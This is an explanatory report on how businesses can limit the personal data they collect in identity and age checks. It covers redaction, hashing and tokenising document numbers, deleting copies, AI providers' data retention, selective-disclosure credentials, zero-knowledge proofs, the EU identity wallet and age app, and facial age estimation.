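Automatic redaction is a compromise for businesses that want to keep some picture of the document. The software finds the unnecessary details, paints over them, saves the result as a new file and deletes the original. The recipient still receives the full image first, which doesn't happen with a copy masked with KopieID, so redaction only helps against later breaches and snooping by staff.

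Redaction can fail in several ways. If the software adds the black bar to a PDF as a separate layer, anyone can remove the bar and read the text. If it covers the address on the front of a North American licence but leaves the barcode on the back, any scanner can still read the address. The unredacted original may also remain in another folder. A sensible precaution is to run the document reader on the redacted file and confirm that it can no longer find the hidden fields.

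### Document numbers, hashes and tokens

A relying party may want to recognise a document later without keeping its number. For example, a casino may need to know whether a visitor's licence belongs to somebody it has banned. Developers often suggest storing a hash of the number instead. A hash function turns any input into a fixed-length string. The same number always produces the same hash, and there is no practical way to run the function backwards.

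For short numbers, an attacker doesn't need to run it backwards. An eight-digit number has only 100 million possible values, so the attacker can hash all of them and see which one matches. On a machine that tests a billion hashes a second, a modest speed for a modern graphics card, this takes:

100,000,000 ÷ 1,000,000,000 = 0.1 seconds

A masked Aadhaar number hides eight of its twelve digits. If a company stores the last four digits next to a plain hash of the full number, a thief can recover the other eight in a tenth of a second. Recovering all twelve from the hash alone would take about 17 minutes. Even a nine-character passport number with a letter or digit in any position would take little more than a day.

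The security file on a passport chip has a related weakness because it contains a plain hash of data group 1. Suppose a thief has the file and already knows the holder's name and passport number. If the passport has no personal number in its machine-readable zone, the thief only has to guess the birth date, expiry date and sex. There are roughly 29,000 × 3,650 × 3, or 318 million, combinations, and trying them all takes a third of a second. A business that deletes the fields but keeps the security file as proof may therefore still hold enough information to recover them.

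Salting the hashes slows an attack on the whole database. The software generates a random value, called a salt, for each record, combines it with the number before hashing, and stores it beside the hash. A thief then has to go through the 100 million values again for each record, so a million records take about 28 hours, whereas a single pass would reveal every number in an unsalted database. Any single record still takes a tenth of a second, because the thief has stolen the salt along with the hash. Salts also make it harder for the casino to find a banned visitor, since it has to hash the new number with every stored salt.

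Adding a secret key to the hash gives much more protection. The software combines the number with one long random key, which the business stores away from the database, ideally in dedicated hardware that never releases it. A thief who has only the database would have to guess the key as well. A 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, and trying them all at a billion a second would take around 10²² years. The same number still produces the same hash, so the casino can look people up. If the key leaks, the attack again takes a tenth of a second. An insider who can submit unlimited numbers to the hashing system can also find matches without seeing the key, so the business should limit and log those requests.

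Tokenisation replaces the document number with a random token and records the pair in a separate, well-guarded table. Nobody can calculate the number from the token because the token is random, but the table becomes an attractive target for attackers. Hashes and tokens remain personal data under the GDPR for a business that holds the key or the table, so the business still needs a reason to keep them and a date for deleting them.

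### Deleting every copy

An image that reaches a server rarely stays in one place. The software may crop the portrait, make a thumbnail and write the whole request to a log. A nightly backup copies all of this. If the scan fails, somebody may paste a screenshot into a support ticket. A vendor that deletes the main file after an hour can truthfully advertise one-hour deletion, even if it keeps its backups for 90 days. If a backup runs during that hour, a copy of the image remains for those 90 days.

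Timed deletion therefore has to start when the image arrives. The software gives the image a random reference and an expiry time, and attaches both to every copy it makes. Logs are easiest to handle if they record only the reference, since they then contain no image to delete.

Images are harder to delete from backups because engineers usually can't remove one record from a large archive. A common solution is to encrypt each image with its own key, store the keys outside the backup, and destroy each key when its image is due for deletion. The backup still contains the encrypted file, but nobody can read it. This fails if another backup contains the keys.

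Support tickets need a rule for staff as well as software. Staff can link to the image in the ticket, so that the link stops working when the image expires, and delete any passport photographs that customers send by email. Otherwise the copy in the ticket can outlast all the others. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, normally deletes data from developers within 30 days but keeps data associated with feedback and bug reports for five years, according to its *How long do you store my organization's data?* A developer who reported a misread licence and attached the image could therefore cause it to be kept for five years instead of 30 days.

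A vendor can test its deletion process by submitting a dummy document with an invented name, waiting until the data should have been deleted, and searching every system for that name. Even deletion that works perfectly only protects against thieves who break in after the image is gone. It doesn't stop malicious software from copying each image as it comes in.

### General-purpose AI models as document readers

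Conventional document readers need a template for each type of document. General-purpose AI models that accept images can often read a card without one, which is useful to a small business whose customers come from many countries. The developer sends the photograph to the provider's servers with an instruction such as "return the date of birth", and the model returns text.

Developers can restrict the reply with an output template, which lists the fields the model may return and the type of each. If the only field is "over 18", with the values true and false, the model cannot return an address. But the model still receives the address, portrait and licence number, and the provider may store them.

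The template itself can leak data. According to Anthropic's *API and data retention*, the company caches templates for up to 24 hours after their last use. It warns healthcare customers not to put patient details in templates, because these lack the protections that cover prompts. For the same reason, a developer who wants the model to compare a licence with a customer's name should keep the name out of the template.

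Sending the whole image reveals the most information, but it is the simplest arrangement and lets the model use the rest of the card, for instance to tell a birth date from an expiry date.

The developer could instead send a crop that contains only the date of birth, so the provider sees a date without a name. But local software has to find the date on the card to make the crop, and software that can find it can often read it too, especially in the machine-readable zone, which is designed to be easy to read. Cropping makes most sense for hard cases such as a worn card or an unfamiliar script. A separate check still has to test the whole document for forgery.

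The most private choice is to download a model and run it on the relying party's own computers. No outside provider then receives anything, but the relying party has to pay for the hardware, measure the model's accuracy, update it and control its own logs. Some companies run downloadable models for customers on their own servers. Fireworks AI's *Zero Data Retention* says that by default the company holds prompts and outputs for these models only in temporary memory. That is the vendor's own claim, and the image still leaves the relying party's premises.

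### What the model providers keep

With default settings, the image can stay on a provider's servers for weeks. OpenAI keeps logs for detecting abuse, which may include prompts and responses, for up to 30 days. Google's *Abuse monitoring* gives a period of 55 days for Gemini models. Anthropic promises deletion within 30 days in its help article, but says in its developer documentation that it does not retain conversation content by default, except for its most capable models. A business that sends passports to Claude would be prudent to plan for 30 days unless its contract is clearer. All three companies say they do not train on data from paying developers without permission.

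Providers may also keep copies outside their abuse logs. OpenAI's Responses endpoint, which can receive images, separately stores data for at least 30 days unless the developer turns this off. Google's *Data logging and sharing* describes another set of logs, for the developer's own use, which Google switches on by default for many calls in projects created since 26 October 2026. Google keeps these logs for up to 55 days, though the developer can shorten this to seven or turn logging off. Logs the developer saves in a dataset, perhaps to test how well the model reads licences, have no time limit. Google also offers discounts of up to 50% on some models to developers who let it use their data for training, but it asks them not to submit personal information, which a document check could hardly avoid doing.

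Businesses can ask for zero data retention, which usually requires the provider's approval. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) promises that the company will not keep prompts or responses after processing a request. The exception is images that its software flags as possible child sexual abuse material, which OpenAI keeps for manual review. Anthropic may keep flagged content for up to two years even under a zero-retention agreement.

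Anthropic also requires 30 days' retention for its Fable and Mythos models unless it expressly agrees otherwise. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some attacks become visible only across many requests, such as when somebody sends hundreds of variations of a prompt hoping that one will work. A passport image sent to one of these models is retained too, even though the reason for the rule has nothing to do with identity documents. A business can avoid this by using a less capable model for a task as simple as reading a date.

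Zero retention can also allow short-lived copies. Google keeps cached data in memory for up to 24 hours and regards this as compatible with zero retention. On its cloud platform for businesses, some Gemini models also store cached data derived from the input on disk for up to 24 hours unless the customer turns this off, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data retention*.

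The terms can change when a business buys the same model through another company. Google Cloud logs prompts, files and responses for OpenAI's main models for up to 30 days by default, and a customer's zero-retention approval from OpenAI does not carry over. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* says that everything sent to Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 may be kept for up to 30 days, but that for most OpenAI models this applies only to requests that AWS's software flags. AWS also offers a setting that stores nothing and blocks any model that requires retention, so a developer cannot choose one by accident. Microsoft may store samples for human review when it detects signs of abuse, but approved customers can turn this storage off. A relying party therefore has to check the terms for the exact model, endpoint and seller it uses.

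### Tampering and re-examination

A relying party has little reason to believe a result from a phone it doesn't control, as critics of on-device processing point out, but if the passport has a chip, a server can check the data that the phone reads from it. Innovatrics' *DOT Android NFC library* includes an option for the vendor's server to authenticate the chip. The server sends a fresh random number, the phone passes it to the chip, and the chip signs it with a private key that nobody can copy out. The server checks that signature and the issuing country's signature on the data. An altered app cannot fake either signature. But for the server to confirm the birth date itself, the phone has to send it data group 1, which includes the name, though the picture can stay on the phone.

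The reply is weaker for a licence without a chip. Phone operating systems can confirm that an app is unmodified, which makes tampering harder, but a determined attacker may get round this. A fake image fed into the camera may also fool a server, but a server lets the vendor notice repeated attempts and keep its tests hidden from forgers. The extra security is probably worth the extra data when someone applies for a loan, but much less obviously so when they buy a bottle of wine.

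The other main objection is that nobody can re-examine a deleted image. A relying party can reduce the problem by recording the document type, the software version, the tests it ran and their scores. It can delete the images of accepted documents at once and keep those of rejected ones until the deadline for complaints has passed. If it reads the document's chip, it can keep data group 1 with the security file, which is stronger evidence than a photograph because anyone can verify the signature years later. An auditor can test whether the system catches forgeries by submitting known fakes, and will learn more that way than by looking through past customers' passports.

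These measures do not replace searching old images for a newly discovered kind of forgery, because the scores cover only what the tests measured at the time. A business that deletes its images accepts that some past frauds will stay hidden in return for having no collection of passport pictures to steal.

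## The case for sending a proof and not the document

Deletion, masking and partial reading all limit the harm after the customer has shown a document to software. A third group would rather the relying party, such as a shop, never received the document. In their approach, a body that already knows the customer's date of birth, such as a driving licence agency, signs the statement "over 18" and sends it to the customer's phone. The shop receives only that statement and the means to check the signature.

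The phone stores the statement in a digital credential, such as a mobile driving licence. A digital credential is a set of facts about a person that an issuer has signed and the person keeps on their own device. A document check looks at the whole card because a forger may have altered any part of it, but nobody can alter a signed fact without invalidating the signature. The shop can therefore check the signature to decide whether the age is genuine, and doesn't need the background print or the barcode. A bank can use the same technique to receive the longer list of facts it needs.

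### Revealing one fact from a signed list

An ordinary digital signature covers a whole file, so if the agency signs a file of 20 facts and the customer deletes 19, the signature no longer matches. Selective disclosure lets the customer show some facts and hide the others without invalidating the signature.

EU law requires its planned identity wallets to support two credential formats, as Fujie and Suzuki (2026), in *A Security Analysis of Verifiable Credential Verification Pipelines*, explain. One is mdoc, the format of mobile driving licences under the standard ISO/IEC 18013-5. The other builds on SD-JWT, an internet standard whose initials stand for "Selective Disclosure for JSON Web Tokens". Both rely on salted hashes. For a credential with 20 facts, one of them "over 18: true", the SD-JWT version works like this:

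1. The agency's software generates a separate random salt for each fact, at least 128 bits long. It joins the salt, the name of the fact and its value into a short string.
2. It hashes each string, which produces 20 digests of 256 bits each.
3. It puts the digests in a list, adds an expiry date and a public key that belongs to the customer's phone, and signs the whole list.
4. It sends the phone the signed list and, separately, the 20 strings.
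5. In the shop, the phone sends the signed list and only the "over 18" string. It also uses its private key to sign a fresh random number from the shop.
6. The shop's software hashes the string and looks for the result in the list. It then checks the agency's signature, the expiry date and the phone's signature.

If a seventeen-year-old changes "false" to "true" in the string, its hash changes and no longer matches any on the list. Somebody who copies the credential to another phone can't sign the shop's random number, because the private key stays on the first phone.

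The salts stop the shop from working out the hidden facts by hashing every possible birth date, as a thief can do with unsalted document numbers. Because the phone never sends the salts of the hidden facts, they protect even a single record, which salts in a stolen database don't do.

With salted hashes, a customer can only reveal a fact or hide it. The hashes can't turn a date of birth into an age, so the agency has to include "over 18" as a separate entry. Without that entry, the customer would have to reveal the birth date. A person who receives the credential at 17 also carries "over 18: false" until the agency issues a new one. A business can also combine entries that look harmless separately. If it learns "over 20: true" and "over 21: false", it knows that the customer is 20.

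The method is simple, which helps with security. Fujie and Suzuki attacked the checking software for three credential formats, and the SD-JWT and mdoc software they tested resisted every attack. The third format, from the web standards body W3C, requires the software to rearrange the data into a standard order before checking the signature. A malicious credential of 1,196 bytes kept that software running for 13.5 seconds.

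### What the shop can still learn

An SD-JWT list contains a digest for every fact, so the shop can count the facts the customer has hidden. *Compact and Selective Disclosure for Verifiable Credentials* (Buldini, Mazzocca and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a patient with a 20-entry health credential who wants a discount at a fitness centre. The patient reveals only the name of the clinic and the date of the last check-up. The fitness centre sees that the credential has many more entries and may wonder about them.

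This is a minor problem for a driving licence, because the number reveals little if every driver's credential has the same entries. The SD-JWT standard also lets issuers add decoy digests that correspond to no fact.

Linking is more serious, because the phone sends the same digests, signature and public key each time the customer uses the credential. Any of these works as a serial number. A wine shop and a chemist that compare their records can tell that the same person visited both, even though each learned only "over 18". If a car-hire firm that saw the customer's name also shares its records, all three can identify the customer. The agency can too, by looking up whom it gave that signature to.

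A credential is unlinkable if nobody can recognise two uses of it as coming from the same person. *A Risk Assessment Framework for Digital Identification Systems* (Woodruff, Drewry and colleagues, 2025) treats unlinkability separately from selective disclosure. The researchers, working at Google, reviewed 37 real and fictional identification products and drew up a list of 22 risk factors that includes both. A system can do well on one and badly on the other. For example, an SD-JWT lets the holder choose which facts to disclose, but its uses can be linked if it is reused.

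### A formal definition of data minimisation

Buldini and colleagues turn data minimisation into a condition that a credential scheme either meets or fails. Let *S* be the set of all the facts in a credential and *D* the facts that the holder chooses to disclose. The scheme satisfies data minimisation if the relying party learns only:

- the facts in *D*
- other information that does not depend on the remaining facts or on how many there are

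SD-JWT fails the second condition because of the visible list. Buldini and colleagues propose CSD-JWT, which replaces the list with a cryptographic accumulator that combines any number of facts into one value of fixed length. For each fact, the issuer also gives the holder a "witness", a value that shows the fact went into the accumulator.

An older kind of accumulator works on the same principle and needs only school arithmetic. Suppose the issuer codes three facts as 3, 5 and 7, with 3 standing for "over 18". It starts from 2, raises it to each of these powers in turn, and keeps only the remainder after dividing by 55:

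2^(3 × 5 × 7) → 32

The order of the facts makes no difference. The witness for "over 18" is what the issuer gets by leaving that fact out:

2^(5 × 7) → 43

The customer sends the shop the accumulator (32), the witness (43) and the fact coded as 3. The shop calculates 43³ = 79,507, divides by 55 and gets a remainder of 32, which matches the accumulator. The accumulator would still be a single number below 55 if the issuer had put in a hundred facts instead of three. With numbers this small, anyone could forge a witness. CSD-JWT uses elliptic curves instead, and creating a witness requires the issuer's private key.

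The scheme also saves space. When a holder reveals one fact out of 100, the message is 93% smaller than with SD-JWT, and for one out of ten it is 67% smaller. Checking it takes a few milliseconds instead of a few microseconds, which no customer would notice. But Buldini and colleagues estimate that a typical identity document holds around 15 facts, and a phone has room for a few hundred more bytes, so the saving matters more for small dedicated devices.

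The definition has two gaps. First, it doesn't cover linking. In CSD-JWT the holder shows the same personal identifier every time, so a wine shop and a chemist can link their records of the same customer. The scheme still meets the definition because the identifier doesn't depend on the hidden facts. Second, the definition doesn't require that the facts the holder chooses to disclose are needed. If a wine shop demands a home address and the customer taps "accept", the address belongs to *D* and the formal condition holds, but the shop has probably broken the GDPR, which allows it to collect only the data it needs.

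### Single-use credentials

The simplest way to stop businesses from matching visits is never to send the same list twice. The issuer makes a batch of copies, each with new salts, a new signature and a new key for the phone, and the phone discards each copy after using it. Two shops that compare records then find only "over 18" in common.

This takes a reasonable amount of extra work. Somebody who proves their age once a day needs about 90 copies every three months. For ten million such people, the issuer has to make 900 million signatures a quarter, or roughly 116 a second, which ordinary servers can easily handle.

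The specification for the EU's age verification app follows this pattern. According to Babenhauserheide (2026), in *Technical issues with Age Attestation that make it a bad idea*, it calls for single-use proofs that people renew every three months. He objects that a server has to record which proofs have been used, which harms people's privacy. That objection is fair if the aim is to stop many people from using the same proof. But the phone can discard used proofs without a server recording them if the aim is only to protect the customer from tracking.

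Even with single-use copies, an issuer and a shop can identify a customer by pooling their records, because the issuer made every copy and can record which signatures it sent to whom.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof is a cryptographic proof that a statement is true, without revealing anything else. The phone proves that it has the agency's signature on a credential that includes "over 18: true". It doesn't send the signature to the shop, so the shop and the agency have nothing to match.

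You can prove that you have something without showing it. Suppose a customer wants to prove that she knows a secret number, 7. All the arithmetic keeps only the remainder after dividing by 23. Her public number is 13, the remainder from 2⁷ = 128.

1. She picks a random number, 4, and sends the shop 2⁴ = 16.
2. The shop replies with a random challenge, 3.
3. She calculates 4 + 3 × 7 = 25. Powers of 2 repeat every 11 steps in this arithmetic, so she can subtract 22, and she sends 3.
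4. The shop checks that 2³ equals 16 × 13³. Both sides leave 8.

A person who doesn't know the secret can prepare a correct answer to only one of the 11 possible challenges. Real systems use numbers hundreds of bits long, which makes a lucky guess practically impossible. The shop learns nothing about the secret because it could have produced the same conversation alone, by choosing the challenge 3 and the answer 3 first, then calculating backwards to find the 16.

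A credential proof shows that the phone holds a signature valid under the agency's public key and that the credential hasn't expired. It can also prove things about hidden facts, such as that the birth date is at least 18 years ago, so the agency doesn't have to predict which ages businesses will ask about.

Buldini and colleagues prefer their own scheme to general-purpose zero-knowledge proofs partly because a phone needs a lot of time and storage to generate them. Newer figures make this less of an obstacle. One approach uses BBS+, a kind of signature designed for such proofs. Fujie and Suzuki cite Wu and Tian's review of 31 studies, which puts a BBS+ proof at roughly 140 bytes and the time to check it at about 12 milliseconds. Checking an SD-JWT that reveals two facts takes under 10 milliseconds. The 140-byte figure seems too low for most credentials, because a proof under the draft internet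 standard for BBS signatures takes at least 272 bytes plus 32 for each hidden fact. Hiding 19 facts therefore takes 880 bytes, which is still far smaller than a photograph of a licence.

BBS+ requires agencies to change how they sign. The other approach keeps ECDSA, a conventional signature that mobile driving licences can already carry. *Anonymous credentials from ECDSA* (2024), by Frigo and shelat at Google, reports that a phone can generate a zero-knowledge proof about a mobile licence in 1.2 seconds. That is slow for a ticket barrier but quick enough for a till or a website.

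A proof cannot hide what the rest of the transaction reveals. A website still receives the visitor's IP address and often an account name, and a wine shop receives the customer's bank card details.

### The EU Digital Identity Wallet

The EU has written this view into law. Regulation (EU) 2024/1183, which amended eIDAS, requires every member state to offer its residents a European Digital Identity Wallet by 24 December 2026. The wallet is an app for storing digital credentials and presenting facts from them. Daily Baltic's *EU digital identity wallet likely to launch in first half of 2027* (2026) quotes Gatis Ozols, a senior Latvian official, as saying on 2 December that hardly any country will meet the deadline. At that point, the European Commission was still working on the certification requirements, and Latvia was still working on its own rules and on procurement.

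By September, three of 27 countries had delivered a wallet, according to Euronews' *EU digital wallet* (2026). Germany had planned to start on 2 January 2027, slightly after the deadline, but by June even that date was in doubt, according to the news report *Starttermin der deutschen Eudi-Wallet 2027 in Gefahr* (2026).

The amended law requires the wallet's technical framework to enable techniques that ensure unlinkability where a service doesn't need to identify the user. Researchers doubt that the design achieves this. *Self-Sovereign Identity and eIDAS 2.0* (Sitouah, Esposito and Bruschi, 2026), a literature review, describes a study by Alvarez and colleagues, which found that the wallet leaves people linkable and doesn't fulfil all its own privacy commitments. In another study in the review, Kutylowski and colleagues conclude that privileged bodies could trace the pseudonyms that the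 wallet's designers suggest, which could expose whistleblowers to retaliation.

Euronews' *One wallet, 27 systems* (2026) reports a similar worry among digital rights groups, who warn that the safeguards aren't ready and that the wallet could make Europeans easier to track. The risk is real because both required formats send stable digests unless the issuer supplies single-use copies. Member states could still prevent much of the tracking by supplying these copies, and the delay gives them some time to do it.

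The number of checks is also likely to grow. The Commission has proposed a KIDS Act that would bring age checks to many more online services, from games and app stores to social media and AI. *EU Commission proposes broad scope for tiered age assurance* (Burt, 2026) reports that the wallets would become the long-term way to carry out these checks. A weakness in unlinkability that hardly matters when someone occasionally buys wine would matter much more if people had to prove their age to open an app.

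### The EU age verification app

While the wallet is late, the Commission has a smaller app that only proves age. The Commission has formally asked all member states to offer the app by the end of 2026, either separately or as part of a wallet, writes Ververis in *O que é preciso saber sobre a App de Verificação de idade* (2026). The app is meant for pornography, gambling, alcohol sales and other services for adults. The EU also wants to use it to enforce a planned ban on social media for children under 13, according to CNA's *How the EU's age-verification app for children would work* (2026).

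On 15 April 2026, Commission president Ursula von der Leyen announced that the app was "technically ready" and that platforms had "no more excuses". As King & Spalding's *When Regulators Build the Age Verification App* (2026) notes, the app has the same technical foundations as the wallet, so the wallet may have similar problems.

Researchers found problems within hours. The security consultant Paul Moore found that the app stored sensitive data, including biometrics and photos, unencrypted on the phone, according to TechRadar's *The EU’s age verification app has a privacy problem*. According to a post on longform.social that reproduces part of a Politico report, a single true-or-false setting controlled the biometric lock, so anyone who could change the setting could skip the lock. A second researcher, Baptiste Robert, confirmed many of the problems. The Commission said a new version, released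 on 17 April, fixed the vulnerability. This version encrypted its stored settings and would not run on phones whose owners had removed the manufacturer's restrictions. Moore tested it and reported that he could easily bypass it too.

These flaws mainly endanger people whose phone falls into the wrong hands. They are embarrassing in an app meant to protect privacy, but programmers can fix them without changing the basic idea.

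Moore's next finding is harder to deal with. TechRadar's *First your age, next your identity* reports that in July he got past version 2026.07-1 with a browser extension. Cybersecurity News' *Researcher Claims Bypass of EU Age Verification App Using Chrome Extension* (2026) explains that the system repeatedly accepted the same "over 18" token without a fresh check or a link to a real person. The article attributes the bypass to a fundamental flaw in anonymous age verification.

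Some conflict between privacy and preventing abuse is part of the design, and more careful programming can reduce it but not remove it. A website can reject old answers by sending a fresh random number each time, so accepting the same token repeatedly looks like a fault in this system. But an adult could connect a phone to the internet and let it answer fresh challenges for anyone who asks. If the proofs are perfectly unlinkable, the website can't detect that a thousand teenagers are using one credential. The app could limit how many proofs it makes in an hour, but only if its users can't alter it.

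The specification also leaves the strongest privacy technique, zero-knowledge proofs, optional. Babenhauserheide points out that its wording is that the app "should" use them, not "shall". People who install the app therefore have no guarantee that their country's version includes them, though he goes too far in concluding that nobody will implement them.

### Businesses that ask for more than they need

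Selective disclosure could leave businesses with more data than they have now, because a phone can send ten facts as easily as one. Woodruff and colleagues warn that data spreads when people share credentials with parties they have no particular reason to trust, such as restaurants, bars and gyms that ask for health credentials. A gym that never photocopied passports might well start asking for a name, address and date of birth once members can send all three with a tap.

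The EU's answer is registration. Under Article 5b of the amended eIDAS law, a business that wants to request data from wallets must first register in the member state where it is established. It has to provide:

- its name, its country and any registration number
- its contact details
- what it intends to use the wallet for, including which data it will request

The business may not ask users for any data beyond what it has registered. Member states must publish these registrations online in a form that software can process, so a journalist or competitor can look up what data a wine merchant asks for. The business also may not refuse a customer who uses a pseudonym, unless the law requires it to identify the customer.

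If the wine merchant registers to ask only whether a customer is over 18 and then requests an address, it breaks the rule and leaves evidence of the breach. But if it also registers to ask for the address, the request complies with Article 5b. The article requires the merchant to declare what data it wants, but doesn't require an official to decide beforehand whether the merchant needs that data. The GDPR's necessity test still applies, though a regulator would normally apply it after a complaint.

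Enforcement also depends on the wallet detecting an excessive request. The 2025 implementing rules let each member state decide whether to issue certificates that list the registered data, which a wallet could automatically compare with the request. Without a certificate, someone has to check the register, and few customers will do that at a till. Article 5b also doesn't cover a business that ignores the wallet and asks for a photograph of a passport.

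### The identity check at the start

Somebody still has to check that the customer is over 18 before signing a statement to that effect. People can set up the EU age app with a passport or an identity card, according to TechGDPR's *Data protection digest 4-18 April 2026* (2026). Kolas (2026), in *Age Verification is an AI Cybersecurity Problem*, argues that even zero-knowledge proofs can therefore leave a "goldmine for hackers" earlier in the process. Babenhauserheide expects most people to enrol by video or audio, which produces the kind of recording that an identity thief wants. He adds that only providers on a list curated by the Commission may enrol people this way, so criminals will know which providers to target.

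The objection is correct about enrolment, but it doesn't follow that credentials are worse than document checks. Somebody who uses a licence to prove their age to 20 websites may leave 20 images of it behind. With a credential, the same person goes through one full check, and the websites never receive the document. Less data is held in total, though it is more concentrated.

That concentration matters more with some issuers than with others. A licensing agency already has the driver's photograph and date of birth, so issuing a credential doesn't have to create a new collection of documents. A private company that enrols people by video does create one, and the company needs the same deletion rules as any other vendor. It can reduce the problem by reading the passport chip instead of photographing the page.

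### People without a suitable phone or document

The app's developers planned to use services from Google and Apple to confirm that the app and the phone are genuine. One participant in GitHub's *Do not add Google Play Integrity integration*, a public discussion of the specification, strongly urges them to drop the plan. A person whose phone runs neither company's approved software might be unable to prove their age. But without such a check, a teenager could install an altered app. Document checks on the customer's own phone have the same problem.

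Other people have an old phone, no phone, or no current passport. Ozols describes the wallet as optional, and the amended eIDAS law prohibits businesses and public bodies from disadvantaging people who don't use it. Services must therefore keep another means of access.

People who can't use the wallet will probably have to send a photograph of a document instead. They would then give up the most data, and many of them will be older or poorer than average. A business that accepts credentials would still have to run a document check for these people, with its own deletion rules, unless it lets them show the card to a clerk at a counter.

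### Lent credentials

A valid proof shows that it came from an adult's phone, but not who was holding the phone. Fortune (2026) reports a survey in which 17% of parents had actively helped a child get round an age check and a further 9% had allowed it or knowingly ignored it. Among the children, 46% thought the checks were easy to bypass. The survey covered age checks generally rather than digital credentials, but a parent who will sit in front of the camera for a child will presumably unlock an app as well.

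A mobile driving licence works well in a shop because it includes the portrait as a separate entry. The customer can reveal the portrait and "over 18" while hiding the name and address. The clerk compares the picture with the customer's face, as with a physical card.

Online, a website could ask for a live selfie and compare it with the portrait, but it would then collect the face scan that the credential was supposed to make unnecessary. The app can instead require a fingerprint or face to unlock it, although the decision on the age-check vendor Yoti has led to a dispute over how data protection law treats this kind of unlocking. This lock also does little good if a parent unlocks the phone and hands it to a child.

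Physical cards have the same weakness, since people can lend their licences to younger siblings. A loan company may still reasonably want to match an applicant's face before paying out £20,000. A website that sells wine already relies on a courier to check the recipient's age at the door, so it has much less reason to collect an image of the buyer's face.

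## The case for not asking for an identity document

Customers who use a credential that reveals only "over 18" still have to prove their age. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, thinks many of these checks should not exist. In a guide to recent legislation, EFF (2026) opposes all laws that make age verification mandatory, because it believes they enable censorship and make it harder to speak and read online.

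People who object to document requests make three claims. Some say no check is needed. Others accept the check but say identity is irrelevant to it, as when a wine shop needs only the customer's age. A third group would let the business look at the document but not copy it. An argument for one of these claims often gives little support to the others.

### The case against mandatory checks

EFF's *Why We Are Against Age Verification Mandates* points out that a website has to check all its visitors to keep out one group. Once the law requires an age check, somebody has to process a document, a face or a record for every adult, which creates data that nobody would hold if the site let everyone in.

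In the United Kingdom, the communications regulator, Ofcom, enforces age checks under the Online Safety Act. Ofcom's *Report on the use of age assurance* (2026) counts over 69 million completed checks on 32 services between July and December 2025, 23 times as many as in the previous six months. Most of these checks probably did not collect an identity document, because other methods were more popular, but each one processed personal data.

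A visitor can't tell whether the site or its vendor keeps the data. EFF describes one American law that lets people hold a website to account for unlawful retention only if they prove it caused them damage. Someone whose licence scan leaks may never be able to trace a later fraud to the site that kept it.

People lose their anonymity when they show a site an identity document, whether or not the data later leaks. Someone looking for information about abortion or sexuality may avoid a site that asks for a passport, even if the site would delete the image within seconds. EFF warns that age gates could close much of the web to everyone but the "verified". They would also shut out some adults altogether, since tens of millions of US residents have no government-issued identification.

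In the United States, this is also a constitutional argument. In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that requires age checks on pornography sites. EFF (2026) argues that the decision does not approve age checks on speech that is lawful for both adults and minors. If that is right, the legal case against checks is much stronger for social media than for pornography.

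In March 2026, over 400 academics signed an open letter asking governments to stop introducing mandates for online age checks. They argued that the technology is easy to get round and could become a global infrastructure for surveillance (MLex, *Researchers urge moratorium on online age checks; warn of censorship, surveillance risks*, 2026). The industry's trade body, the Age Verification Providers Association, replied the next day that the academics had judged all age checks by centralised designs that depend heavily on identity (AVPA, 2026). The reply has some merit, because digital credentials show that better designs exist. But a mandate applies to good and bad designs alike, and a visitor usually can't tell them apart.

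Opponents of mandates offer safer design as an alternative. Better Internet for Kids (2026) describes a joint statement in which more than 170 organisations and experts ask the European Commission to make services safe by design instead of banning children from them. For example, a platform can stop strangers from messaging anyone who hasn't agreed to it without knowing anyone's age. The UK's planned social media ban for under-16s partly allows for this approach. According to *Ofcom names four age checks for UK under-16 ban* (2026), platforms can avoid the ban by redesigning the features that the government considers unsafe. Pornography sites can't do the same, because the law is meant to keep children from the content itself.

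### Looking at a document without copying it

Many British shops follow a policy called Challenge 25, asking for identification only if a customer looks younger than 25. A 22-year-old has to show a card but a 40-year-old doesn't, and the shop keeps no record of either customer. The shop therefore can't prove later that it checked a particular customer, and a clerk will miss some good forgeries. When the purchase is a bottle of wine, collecting less data seems worth these drawbacks.

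Showing a card without copying it is harder online, because a camera has to send an image before anyone can look at it. Staff could inspect the card over live video without recording it, but the customer would have to trust them. A shop could instead check cards in person and sell each customer a single-use code to enter on a website. This would keep the website from learning who the customer was and the shop from learning where the code was used, but the buyer could pass the code to a fifteen-year-old.

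### Estimating age from a face

Most people who complete an age check on a British pornography site never show a document. On the sites that Ofcom studied, facial age estimation accounted for 68% of completed checks between July and November 2025. *Explaining facial age estimation* (Rijo, 2026) defines it as software that predicts a person's age from a picture of their face without trying to identify them. A model trained on faces of known ages estimates the person's age, and the site compares the estimate with a pass mark.

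The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs independent tests of this software. Its usual measure is the mean absolute error, which is the average size of the gap between estimated and true ages. According to NIST, the best software in 2014 had an error of 4.3 years. Rijo gives a more recent NIST figure of 3.08 years.

An error of three years matters little for a 40-year-old but a great deal for a 17-year-old. Suppose that the errors follow a bell curve with an average size of 3.08 years, which gives a standard deviation of about 3.9 years. These are the shares of people who would pass:

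| True age | Pass mark of 18 | Pass mark of 25 |
|---|---|---|
| 17 | 40% | 2% |
| 20 | 70% | 10% |
| 25 | 97% | 50% |
| 30 | Over 99% | 90% |

With a pass mark of 18, the software would let in two out of five 17-year-olds. Raising the mark to 25 stops nearly all of them, but sends nine out of ten 20-year-olds to a second check, which often requires a document. Ofcom recommends the higher mark, which it calls a "challenge age" after the shop policy. Of the five social media services Ofcom studied that put age gates on adult content, four used face estimation without a challenge age.

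Real errors don't follow a bell curve exactly. In NIST's first results, from May 2024, the share of under-age people in one set of photographs who passed a Challenge 25 test ranged from 4.7% with the best software to 35.3% with the worst, according to Biometric Update's *Biometric age estimation graduates with high marks from NIST, ACCS*. Even the lowest rate was more than twice the 2% in the table.

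The errors also vary by age. Biometric Update's *Yoti trumpets NIST age estimation results and testing plans* reports that software from the British vendor Yoti had the lowest error for 13- to 16-year-olds in October 2024, at 1.88 years. The software still placed only 57% of them in the right age band, and it wrongly placed 8.3% of 8- to 12-year-olds in that band. Vendors have since submitted newer versions.

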